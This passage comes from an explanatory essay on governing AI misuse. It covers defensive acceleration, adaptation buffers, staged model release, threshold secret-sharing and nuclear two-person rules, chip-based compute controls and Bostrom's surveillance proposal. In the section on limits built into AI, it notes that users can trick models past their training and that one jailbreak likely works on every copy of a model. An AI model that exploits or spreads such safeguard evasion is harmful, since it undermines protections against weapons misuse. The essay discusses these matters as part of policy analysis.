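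Legal liability could supply some of the missing incentive. Buterin would make users of AI pay for the harm they do with it, and would extend some liability to the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He also suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over to carry out a catastrophic attack. A power company would then have a reason to secure its computers, whatever it thought of d/acc. Liability wouldn't deter a murderer who expects to die in the attack, but it could push the owners of his likely targets to protect them better.

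#### Mandatory diffusion

In *Balance of Power* (December 2025), Buterin turned from what people build to who controls it. He argues that clumsiness and leaks of knowledge to rivals used to stop the largest organisations from pulling ever further ahead. Automation makes these organisations less clumsy, and proprietary technology reduces the leaks because a company can let a billion people use a product without letting any of them inspect or change it.

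Buterin's remedy is mandatory diffusion, in which governments make leaders share what they know. Some rules already have this effect. The European Union requires phones to use the same charging socket, and some governments ban contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Buterin also suggests a higher tax on more proprietary products, with no tax for a company that shares its technology with the world.

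This is meant to stop one company or government from getting far enough ahead to dominate everybody, which protective technology alone might not do. But it makes d/acc riskier. If leading companies had to share every advance immediately, malicious actors would get each new ability sooner, and defenders would lose the months in which only they had it. Buterin relies on better defences to make the wider spread safe, so the order in which technologies are released matters a great deal. Companies could immediately share a new air filter or a method people can use to find flaws in their own software, and hold back a more dangerous ability until the relevant defences were working.

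### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recommends a strategy centred on the months when only a few companies have an ability. She starts by observing that building the best AI model costs more each year, while matching any given level of performance costs less.

A government that wants to know how close companies are to superintelligence can therefore watch the few with the largest computers. Toner calls this a frontier target. But a government that wants to stop novices from using AI to make smallpox has a "fixed-capability target", and must control every model above a certain level of ability, however cheap such models become. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have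 to watch anyone who owned enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner thinks that trying to stop the spread of such models for ever would fail and would do a lot of damage to freedom. She would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could train the people who run power grids, build new security tools with the best models, stockpile protective equipment, expand DNA screening and plan how to recover from a large attack.

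*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues that controlling the spread of AI blocks good uses along with bad ones, and becomes less practical as more developers can build it. The paper divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. At a hospital, the law might deter people from attacking the computers, software patches might keep attackers out, and backups and paper records might keep the wards open if an attacker got in.

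Companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models closed for longer, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparations start before the abilities arrive. Toner thinks the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens has already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

Toner doesn't promise that this will work. Several new threats might arrive at once, in the middle of an economic or political crisis. A new technique might also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, in which case there would be no buffer. She says that if AI advances very quickly, she doesn't "particularly like our chances".

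### Early access and staged release

Companies create a buffer when they release a model in stages, first to a few trusted users and later to everybody. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic's Project Glasswing applied the idea to software flaws on a much larger scale, and OpenAI's programme for vetted biodefence developers does something similar for disease.

Toner expects that having the newest model will let defenders beat attackers with last year's, but only to some extent and in some cases. Somebody still has to do the slower work, such as manufacturing vaccines, during the buffer before attackers get the same capabilities.

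The United States government has also wanted early access to top AI models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to them up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

But on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for every customer. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity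 alarm* (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reviewed those concerns and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

The ban showed that a company can withdraw a closed model quickly, which nobody can do once people have downloaded a model. It was a clumsy way to gain time, though. Eighteen days may be enough to examine a model, but not to secure a country's hospitals, and customers who were using the models for defence lost them too.

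Giving the government access to a model for thirty days before its release has a similar limit. Officials can test the model and protect their own networks, but the public benefits only if officials share what they learn. Lawfare's analysis calls this a licensing system in practice. If so, a central authority now decides when people may use the strongest models, and Buterin hoped defensive technology would make that sort of arrangement unnecessary.

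### How long does the buffer last?

The delay before open-weight models catch up is a reasonable measure of the buffer, because anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the lag in cybersecurity is six to seven months. The lag in overall ability seems to be shorter. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best public closed models. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the full buffer includes the months they wait before releasing them.

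Prices are falling as well. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in one year, $59 in two and less than $5 in three. Some prices have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. An ability that only governments can afford at first may therefore be within a lone attacker's budget a few years later, even if the model never becomes open.

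Some defences fit into a buffer of this length, and others don't come close.

| Defence | Time it takes | Done in six or seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Installing an existing patch, if the organisation tries | days or weeks | yes |
| Repairing a flaw before Project Zero publishes it | up to 90 days | yes |
| A new vaccine, under CEPI's target | 100 days | yes, if anyone can meet the target |
| The first Covid-19 vaccines | about 11 months | no |
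| The new US policy on DNA screening, from issue to full effect | about 11 months | no |
| Cleaner air, if owners wait for ventilation equipment to wear out | roughly 15 to 20 years | no |

The vaccine rows need careful reading, because work on a vaccine against a new disease can't start until someone has identified the disease. During the buffer, defenders can build the factories, run trials of broad vaccines and agree on who will pay. The ventilation figure is a rough estimate based on how long the equipment usually lasts, and a government in a hurry could go much faster.

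Even defences that look fast enough in a plan can take too long in practice. Glasswing's partners got their model in April 2026. If open-weight models followed six or seven months later, attackers could download something comparable in October or November. Defenders had clearly not finished by then, even allowing for repairs missing from Glasswing's public ledger.

If a defence takes longer than the buffer, an early forecast can make up the difference. With a six-month buffer, a measure that takes 11 months would be five months late, but it would be on time if a forecast prompted work to start five months before the first model had the ability. This is a strong reason to start with the slowest defences. We can tell that cleaner air would help without knowing exactly what next year's AI will do.

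Spreading defences somewhat late need not be disastrous either. In the earlier example of ten million capable people and no defences, the risk of a successful attack is about 1 per cent a year. A five-month delay would therefore carry a total risk of about 0.4 per cent, and a 15-year delay about 14 per cent. These figures depend on guesses, but they suggest that defenders should keep working on a defence after they have missed the deadline.

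Governments could also try to slow AI development directly. Buterin wants them to be able to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless international bodies kept authorising them, but consumer devices would be exempt. If the pause delayed the spread of a dangerous ability by as long as it lasted, a six-month buffer would become 18 to 30 months. That might be enough time to build vaccine factories, but not to refit most of the world's buildings.

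Buterin regards both liability and the pause as stopgaps, because he expects a laptop to be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today in about five years. Toner thinks the delay is often only a couple of years. A pause helps only if people use it to build defences that will still work when it ends.

### One weapon without a defence

All of this assumes that a defence can be built. Critics of d/acc reply that very capable AI may make many kinds of devastating weapon cheap, and that the plan fails if even one of them has no affordable defence. Mirror bacteria might be a weapon of that kind, with no affordable defence. Suppose AI makes ten kinds of weapon cheap, and each has a 90 per cent chance of having an affordable defence. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten have one is only about 35 per cent.

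Defenders also have to cover every target, while an attacker can put all his effort into the weakest. Releasing two diseases at once would be much easier for him than preparing for both would be for everyone else. A country could spend hundreds of billions on a missile shield and then lose a city to a bomb in a shipping container.

Waiting to see whether defences spread first is dangerous, because a model's parameters can't be recalled after release, even if the model later turns out to help with a weapon that nobody can stop. So even if every weapon will one day have a defence, somebody has to keep the most dangerous capabilities from spreading until people have installed those defences. In the meantime, only a few companies or governments would have those capabilities.

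A weapon with no cure may still be hard to make or use, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and time, and has to avoid being noticed. Nobody has a vaccine against mirror bacteria, for example, but suppliers could refuse to sell the unusual mirror-image ingredients that building them would probably require. Some defences also work against many weapons. Respirators and clean air would slow different airborne diseases that would each need their own vaccine.

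Layers of defence help less against a weapon that someone can make from ordinary supplies. If stopping it meant inspecting every laboratory and every delivery on Earth, controlling access to the AI might be less intrusive. Critics are right that some other controls are still needed even when defences are spread.

Those controls might apply to only a few technologies. Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel argue in *Protecting society from AI misuse* (2025) for targeted restrictions on certain capabilities, which could include limits on who may use some models and for what purposes, and filters on the models' answers. Better defences would shorten the list of things to restrict. If people had good protection against engineered viruses but none against mirror bacteria, companies could release models that excelled at ordinary virology and withhold only those able to help with mirror bacteria.

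This would be a sensible compromise if companies could cleanly separate the dangerous abilities from the rest. At present they can't reliably, because so much of the knowledge is dual-use. So some useful models would have to stay closed for longer than their other abilities justify.

The alternatives are also dangerous. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort could at least focus on controlling the bomb material. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, but a given capability requires fewer of them each year, so inspectors would have to watch more and more people to keep it from spreading.

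Many people also dislike the idea of any one group monopolising powerful AI. In nine small social media polls, Buterin asked whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years for everyone or let one company, government or international body monopolise it with a ten-year lead. A majority chose delay in every poll. His followers are not a random sample of the public, but the results are some evidence against plans that rely on public trust in a single guardian.

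The possibility of one weapon that can't be defended against is therefore a strong objection to releasing everything and hoping that defences turn up, but a much weaker one to releasing abilities one at a time, as defences against them are shown to work, and holding a few back for as long as necessary. The hardest part of that plan is deciding who keeps the abilities that are held back.

### Who gets protected first?

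Defences also tend to reach rich people first. At the start of 2022, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Early access to AI has a similar bias, because the natural partners for a company like Anthropic are other large companies. This does less harm in software than it does with physical defences such as air filters or respirators. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in its products, every school that installs the update gets the fix, whereas air filters installed in a bank don't protect the school next door.

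Unequal protection is unfair, and it can fail to protect even the rich. Suppose each person with a disease infects two others, and the richest fifth of the population has perfect protection. If everyone mixes evenly, each case still leads to 1.6 others, so the outbreak keeps growing among everybody else. The rich might stay healthy, but the people who grow their food and run their power stations would get sick. Similarly, hackers can reach well-defended customers through a poorly defended supplier.

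Investors will fund some defences. In its podcast interview with Buterin, 80,000 Hours advertised a programme that covers living costs for founders of defensive companies for 12 weeks, in return for an option to invest $250,000. But investors need customers who can pay, and many of the people who most need protection can't. Buterin says most of the leading projects in the fields he wants to speed up, including vaccines, are proprietary. He thinks this makes the public trust them less and encourages countries to compete to control an industry instead of protecting everyone sooner.

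He would like to fund more of this work as public goods, which benefit many people but are hard to sell. One method is quadratic funding, in which a sponsor tops up small donations. In the basic version, a project that receives donations *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on ends up with

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².

If one person gives $100, the project gets $100, but if 100 people give $1 each, it gets $10,000, and the sponsor pays the difference. The formula favours projects that help many people a little, as clean air does. Buterin admits that in practice it can become a popularity contest where useful but obscure projects get nothing. It also needs a sponsor with enough money, which for vaccines or ventilation across whole countries probably means governments.

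Mandatory diffusion could help poorer countries that have factories to make a shared vaccine design, but it would help those without factories much less. Liability could make matters worse, because a rural clinic that can't afford to secure its computers can't afford to pay for the damage when someone hijacks them. To protect everyone, rich countries would have to pay for equipment, staff and repairs in places that will never be profitable customers, and do much of this before an attack frightens them into it.

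## Can dangerous powers be divided so that no one can use them alone?

If companies hold back an ability until people can defend against it, somebody still has that ability in the meantime and could be malicious. One precaution is to divide the power so that nobody can use it unless others agree.

Suppose 100 people can each release a deadly disease alone, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being malicious, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Now suppose they are divided into 50 fixed pairs, and both members of a pair must agree before they can release the disease. The chance that both members of a given pair are malicious is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, so the chance that this is true of at least one pair is about 0.5 per cent.

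The pairs have to be fixed, though. If any two of the 100 could act together, a malicious holder could look for a partner among the other 99. The chance that the group contains enough malicious people to act is 26 per cent if any two can do so, 8 per cent if it takes three, and 0.3 per cent if it takes five. The real risk would probably be lower, because looking for a partner is dangerous when nearly everyone he approached would report him.

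### Sharing a secret

The mathematics of dividing a power comes from cryptography. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their papers so that any six can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every possible group of five needs a lock that only the other six scientists can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

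Shamir replaced the padlocks with a curve. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two keyholders should be able to recover it. Someone draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, say *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each keyholder one point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two keyholders can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. A keyholder with only one point can draw a line from it to any number on the axis, and so learns nothing. (To make this exactly true, Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which leaves every possible secret equally likely.)

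If three keyholders should have to agree, a parabola takes the place of the line, because three points determine a parabola and two don't. The general formula is

*q*(*x*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹,

where *a*₀ is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Any *k* of the *n* keyholders can work out the whole curve, while *k* − 1 of them know no more than a stranger does. This is a threshold scheme, an arrangement in which at least *k* of *n* keyholders must agree before anyone can use a power. The secret might be the password to a laboratory's freezer or the key that decrypts an AI model.

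The organisers can give a senior person two points instead of one. They can also switch to a new curve with the same secret from time to time, so that a thief who steals one point this year and two next year can't combine them.

### Deadlock, lost keys and collusion

Requiring more people to agree makes misuse less likely, but it also makes it more likely that nobody can use the power when it is needed. The table assumes five keyholders, each with a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10 per cent chance of being unable to take part because of illness, a lost key or a quarrel.

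| How many of the five must agree | Chance that corrupt keyholders can act | Chance that honest use is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three out of five points looks like a good compromise for most purposes. It fits the pattern Shamir recommends, *n* = 2*k* − 1. If two keyholders lose their points, the other three can still recover the secret. A thief who steals only two points learns nothing about it.

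Even experts can misjudge how many keyholders to require. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which three trustees each held part of a key, and counting the votes required all three parts. One trustee lost his, and the association had to void the election. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that it decided to vote again with a rule of two out of three. The new rule allows for one lost key, but it also lets two trustees collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. One of Schneier's readers suggested requiring three out of five, which would have stopped two trustees from colluding and allowed for two lost keys.

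The table also assumes that the keyholders are independent, and this assumption is the most likely to fail. If there is a 1 per cent chance that one government, employer or blackmailer controls all five, the risk under the three-out-of-five rule rises from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Adding more keyholders of the same kind would hardly reduce that risk. Choosing people who don't trust each other would help more. Shamir thought his scheme ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". But such people are also the most likely to block each other out of spite, which could leave the group deadlocked.

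The key is also vulnerable when the keyholders agree to use it. In Shamir's example, a company's cheque-signing machine rebuilds the full key from three executives' cards, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The executives have to trust that the machine destroys it. Newer methods let each keyholder sign separately, so that the full key never exists in one place.

### The record of nuclear weapons

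The best-known divided power is the ability to fire a nuclear weapon. American rules require at least two people to be present at many stages of handling one. According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, this is meant to prevent one person acting alone from doing anything unauthorised or incorrect. In missile silos, the crew must turn two keys at nearly the same time, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both.

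A rule about who must be present doesn't help if somebody takes the weapon away. Around 1960 American inspectors in Europe found allied aircraft on the runway with American nuclear bombs on board and foreign pilots in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle. President Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (The White House, June 1962) committed the government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons it had placed with NATO commands. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code, which its guards normally don't have. The early locks were mechanical, but later ones are electronic and can permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

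People were slow to use the locks properly. When two NATO members quarrelled in 1974, the US defence secretary learned that many of the weapons in Europe still had no locks. The unlocking code at US missile silos was reportedly eight zeros for years. Officers who expect to need a weapon in a hurry have a reason to choose a code everybody knows, but such a code doesn't divide control of the weapon.

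In August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads between bases by mistake. The US Air Force then substantially rewrote its handling rules, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. One change made a single person responsible for both accounting for the weapons and having custody of them, which had been separate jobs. Dividing responsibility isn't always safer, because two people may each assume that the other has checked the warheads, and then neither does.

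Despite these lapses, there has been no known unauthorised nuclear explosion in more than 60 years. That is a good record, but we can't tell from it how much the locks helped, since most of the officers involved presumably never wanted to start a war.

The division also stops below the president. The US president alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2024), and advisers who disagree still have to pass on the order. According to the 2020 edition, the president doesn't need Congress to agree either. So the system protects the world from a rogue crew much better than from a rogue president. The president has sole authority because there might be only minutes to respond to an attack, and a committee might not decide in time.

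Amodei fears that AI could extend this weakness to conventional forces. A human army is an informal threshold scheme, because an order to fire on a crowd fails if enough soldiers refuse. An army of autonomous drones might need only a handful of people to operate it. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may have to help oversee such weapons.

### The key to the internet's address book

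A civilian example has run in public since 2010. The domain name system translates names such as bbc.co.uk into the numerical addresses that computers use. A forged entry could send a bank's customers to a fake website, so operators sign the entries digitally. Each signature depends on one above it, up to a single root key.

ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) describes how ICANN guards the root zone key it is responsible for. ICANN keeps the key in two secure facilities in the United States, and staff take it out of its safe four times a year to sign new records. Each facility has seven outside volunteers, at least three of whom must attend each signing. Another seven hold what is needed to rebuild the key after a disaster. Auditors watch the ceremony, and ICANN films all of it and broadcasts it online. The volunteers pay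 their own travel costs, which is meant to keep them independent. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* says that nobody directly affiliated with ICANN or the companies that run the root can volunteer.

In the first 14 ceremonies, ICANN didn't have to remove any volunteer for lack of integrity. Later problems have been more mundane. In February 2020, a lock on one of the safes failed during maintenance the day before a ceremony, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). A locksmith had to drill the safe open. In APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), one of the volunteers recalls that a job of "a few hours" took two days, and that luckily three of them could stay. The delay did no harm, because ICANN prepares signatures well before anyone needs them.

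Two months later the pandemic prevented most people from travelling. Four volunteers sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who used them on the volunteers' behalf, as Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports. For that ceremony the staff had both the equipment and the keys, a combination the volunteers were there to prevent. Sending the keys was probably the right decision, and there is no sign that anybody abused the arrangement. But an emergency also gives someone with bad intentions a good opportunity to ask for an exception.

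### Copying, rebuilding and collusion

Nuclear weapons and the root key are unusually easy powers to divide. A thief can't copy a warhead, and the material for a new one is very hard to make. The root key is only information, so a thief could copy it in principle, but it stays inside devices designed to prevent that. Anyone could create a new root key, but the world's computers wouldn't accept it. In both cases the main remaining danger is that the holders collude.

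An AI model is much harder to divide. Its parameters are stored in a file, and a thief who copies that file gains the model's full power, even though the rightful holders still have the original. Other people can also build a similar model without stealing anything. A scheme for dividing the power of AI therefore has to withstand copying, rebuilding and collusion, but a threshold scheme alone addresses only collusion.

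### Limits built into the AI

One way to keep a malicious person from acting alone is to make the AI a second keyholder, so that a user who needs its help with a weapon can be refused. Amodei describes two such safeguards at Anthropic. The company trains its Claude models on a written constitution with a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Because users can trick any model into ignoring its training, since mid-2025 Anthropic has also run a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons.

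As with the defences against disease, two layers are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Copies of a model don't count as separate layers. All copies of Claude have the same training, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest, and asking five copies to vote would add little. Models from different companies might be more independent, though companies train them on much of the same text.

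Classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, so a company that spent $1 billion a year running such models could save about $50 million by switching its classifier off. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping its classifier whatever the others do, though everybody is safer if they all keep them. Five per cent is a small price for protection against a plague, and if a law required every company to use a classifier, none would lose business to a rival that went without one. Amodei would start with laws that require companies to be open about their safeguards, and he thinks the time for specific rules on biological weapons may be close.

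#### AI that obeys the law

A list of forbidden weapons doesn't cover other kinds of harm, such as persecuting a minority. Building AI that refuses to break the law would be a broader limit, but it would be hard to specify. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, who then gives it an order that might be unconstitutional. Somebody has to decide beforehand how confident the AI must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. An AI that refused at the slightest doubt would be useless in a crisis, but one that refused only when certain would hardly ever refuse, because lawyers can find an argument for almost any order.

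Obeying the law also doesn't protect against a government that writes bad laws. Forethought suggests that AI should refuse to help with intensely power-seeking actions even when they are legal. This would be valuable if someone tried to use AI to seize control of a country, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever defines "power-seeking". A company could divide that influence by requiring several people, including some from outside the company, to approve any change to a model's rules.

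Without such a requirement, built-in limits restrict customers much more than they restrict the company, because employees who can retrain a model can give it different rules. Amodei suggests that AI companies could publicly commit not to let any individual use large amounts of computing power without being accountable for it. This would be a kind of two-person rule, but so far it is only a suggestion.

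#### Open-weight models

These limits don't hold for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards without anyone else's agreement. They also don't hold for stolen copies of closed models, or for models that another group builds without limits. Built-in limits therefore protect the public only from models that stay on a responsible company's computers. Those include the strongest models today, so the limits are worth having, but the protection lasts only until an open model is equally capable. The limits do more to lengthen the adaptation buffer than to remove the need for one.

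### Several parties at the start switch

A copied model can lose its software limits, so some researchers would put the limits in the chips instead. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a scheme in which AI chips would start a large job only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures. The parties might be regulators, independent auditors and an international body. They could vote on training a new model or on using an existing one. The proposal is speculative, and the paper recommends it only for extreme cases, if at all.

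The paper compares the scheme to the locks on nuclear weapons, but in one way the scheme is more like the cryptographers' election. If every party has to sign, any one of them can stop the job by losing a key or refusing. The paper warns that vetoes could concentrate enormous power in those who hold them. For example, a country might block a rival's harmless medical model until the rival made a trade concession. A threshold scheme would reduce this danger. If any three of five parties could approve a job, blocking it would take three refusals.

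Waiting for approval can also harm people. If a committee took a month to approve using a strong model to design vaccines, an outbreak could grow eightfold in the meantime. The parties could avoid this delay by approving defensive uses in advance, if they could tell those uses apart from attacks.

They would also need to know what they were voting on. A developer may not want to reveal its methods to a committee that includes its competitors' governments. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else, might allow a developer to show that a training run is below an agreed size. Proving that the resulting model is harmless would be much harder, because nobody knows how to define that mathematically.

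The parties could agree on general rules and build the enforcement into the hardware, instead of voting on every job. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes chips that enforce rules automatically, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Several countries would set and update the rules together, and none could change them alone. Anyone could inspect the design, and the chips would have to resist tampering even by governments. Such resistance would be very hard to achieve, since a government that owns the chips can study them in its own laboratories for years.

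Countries would also have to check on each other. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the kinds of claims they might need to verify, including how large a training run was, which safety tests the developer carried out, what the model can do and how people are using it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes international institutions for AI modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

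A milder arrangement would need no new chips. Companies that rent out computing power could refuse to run a large AI system until its developer showed them the results of an audit. This would make it harder for the developer to act alone, but the companies earn money by agreeing to run the system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* therefore recommends that regulators set the conditions and the companies only enforce them.

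#### How well would this work?

Requiring approval for training does not stop someone from stealing a copy of the trained model. Approval for *use* would help, but only if the thief has no suitable chips without the lock. Many such chips already exist and will go on working for years.

Rebuilding is a worse problem because AI needs less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and the parties have to approve any training run that large. If the amount needed halves every year, it will be about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, and a developer could train the ability without approval. If the parties lowered the limit to match, they would have more and more people to watch, like Toner's inspectors. Specialised models make this harder still. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, became superhuman at its task with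 far less computing power than a leading chatbot needs.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that new methods could also let developers train leading models on scattered hardware and escape rules that assume one large, visible data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* agrees that such training would be harder to detect and shut down, but argues that export controls would still work. This seems right, since developers would still need to get the chips.

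The risk of collusion depends mostly on who the parties are. Five agencies whose heads all answer to the same president are closer to one keyholder than to five. Parties from rival countries would be more independent, but they would probably also disagree more often.

A switch that could stop the world's AI chips would also be dangerous. A hacker or hostile government that took control of it could shut down the computers that hospitals and banks depend on, or threaten to. If anyone builds such a switch, turning chips off should require several keys too.

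### Spreading the hardware across countries

Another proposal is to spread data centres and the supply of chips over several countries, so that none of them controls everything. This could mean either separate projects or a shared one. If ten countries each have all they need to run the strongest AI, each can act alone. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is nearly 10 per cent. If the ten countries instead share one project and six must agree on how to use it, the risk of malicious use is negligible as long as they are independent of one another.

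The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership between "bridge powers", mostly middle-sized countries that could not easily compete with the United States or China alone. Its precedents are the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. The partnership would give its members more influence over AI, but joint ownership doesn't by itself divide control, because the country hosting the data centre could send soldiers to seize it. Amodei has a similar worry about large data centres that companies are building in undemocratic countries. The partners could encrypt the model's parameters and split the key among themselves using Shamir's method, so that soldiers who seized the building would get the chips but not a usable model. However, the model has to be decrypted somewhere to run, and soldiers who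 arrived while it was running might capture the decrypted parameters.

The supply of chips already resembles a divided power. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips, and American companies design most of them. In effect, each of these countries can veto new supplies, but the veto ends when a chip reaches its buyer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses extending the veto with chips that need a digital licence, which a regulator would renew periodically. Without a valid licence, the chip would slow down or stop.

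### Chokepoints

Licences need a chokepoint, something an attacker has to buy, such as enriched uranium for bombs or custom DNA for engineered viruses. The supplier becomes an unwitting keyholder, because the attacker can't act without the sale. Amodei calls chips and chipmaking machines the "single greatest bottleneck" to powerful AI, and wants the United States to stop selling them to China.

The arithmetic of keyholders applies to suppliers too. If an attacker can buy from any of 20 companies, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being careless, the chance that at least one will sell to him is 88 per cent. If he needs three things, each sold by only one company, with the same chance of carelessness, his chance of getting all three is 0.1 per cent. So a chokepoint protects people best when there are few suppliers and the attacker needs several scarce things.

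Chokepoints can't stop anyone from copying a design, but they can make the copy useless to someone who lacks the material to build it. However, withholding something valuable gives buyers a reason to make it themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that export controls on chips encourage the targeted countries to develop their own, which would eventually remove the chokepoint. Suppliers can also collude with buyers or ignore suspicious orders, because they earn money only when they sell.

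Chip controls also cover only the largest uses of computing. The paper advises leaving out consumer devices as far as possible, partly to protect privacy. It also suggests limiting how fast an AI chip can exchange data with chips outside a small approved group. People could still run ordinary programs on these chips, but linking thousands of them to train a leading model would be slow. This compromise is reasonable while dangerous models need thousands of chips, but it would stop working if a model that fits on a home computer could do the same damage.

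*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) considers a case where no chokepoint is left, because superintelligence has revealed a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build. This would be one of Nielsen's recipes for ruin, and anyone with the instructions could act alone. Bostrom and his colleagues think that preventing or containing such a device could require "extreme and novel forms" of global agreement, surveillance, restraint and cooperation, or else putting some actor far enough ahead of everyone else to stabilise the world.

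## How much surveillance would a safe distributed world need?

If no supplier or second keyholder can stop an attacker, someone has to notice what he is doing in time to stop him. Bostrom's answer is preventive policing, in which states watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction.

### Bostrom's freedom tag

Bostrom imagines an extreme version, which he deliberately gave an Orwellian name, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound for an AI to interpret. If the wearer's hand movements or surroundings look suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can question the wearer or send an inspector or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that already have enough sensors. Software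 blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people monitor the officers.

He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, watching everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. The $140 figure is hypothetical, however.

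Bostrom considers something this drastic because the milder measures all have gaps. In his easy nukes scenario, neither secrecy nor control of materials would work, and the threat of prison doesn't deter people who don't care what happens to them. Governments might also have only days to react if a blogger explained how to misuse a new scientific paper, and a surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore discusses building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, every country would need such a system, because plotters would move to any country without one.

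Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The paper describes what general protection would require, and he lists serious dangers. A mass surveillance system could protect a despot from rebellion or help an intolerant majority find everyone with unpopular beliefs. Even on standby, it would be "turnkey totalitarianism". It also wouldn't stop governments from attacking each other, and it might make wars worse by giving governments more control over their own people.

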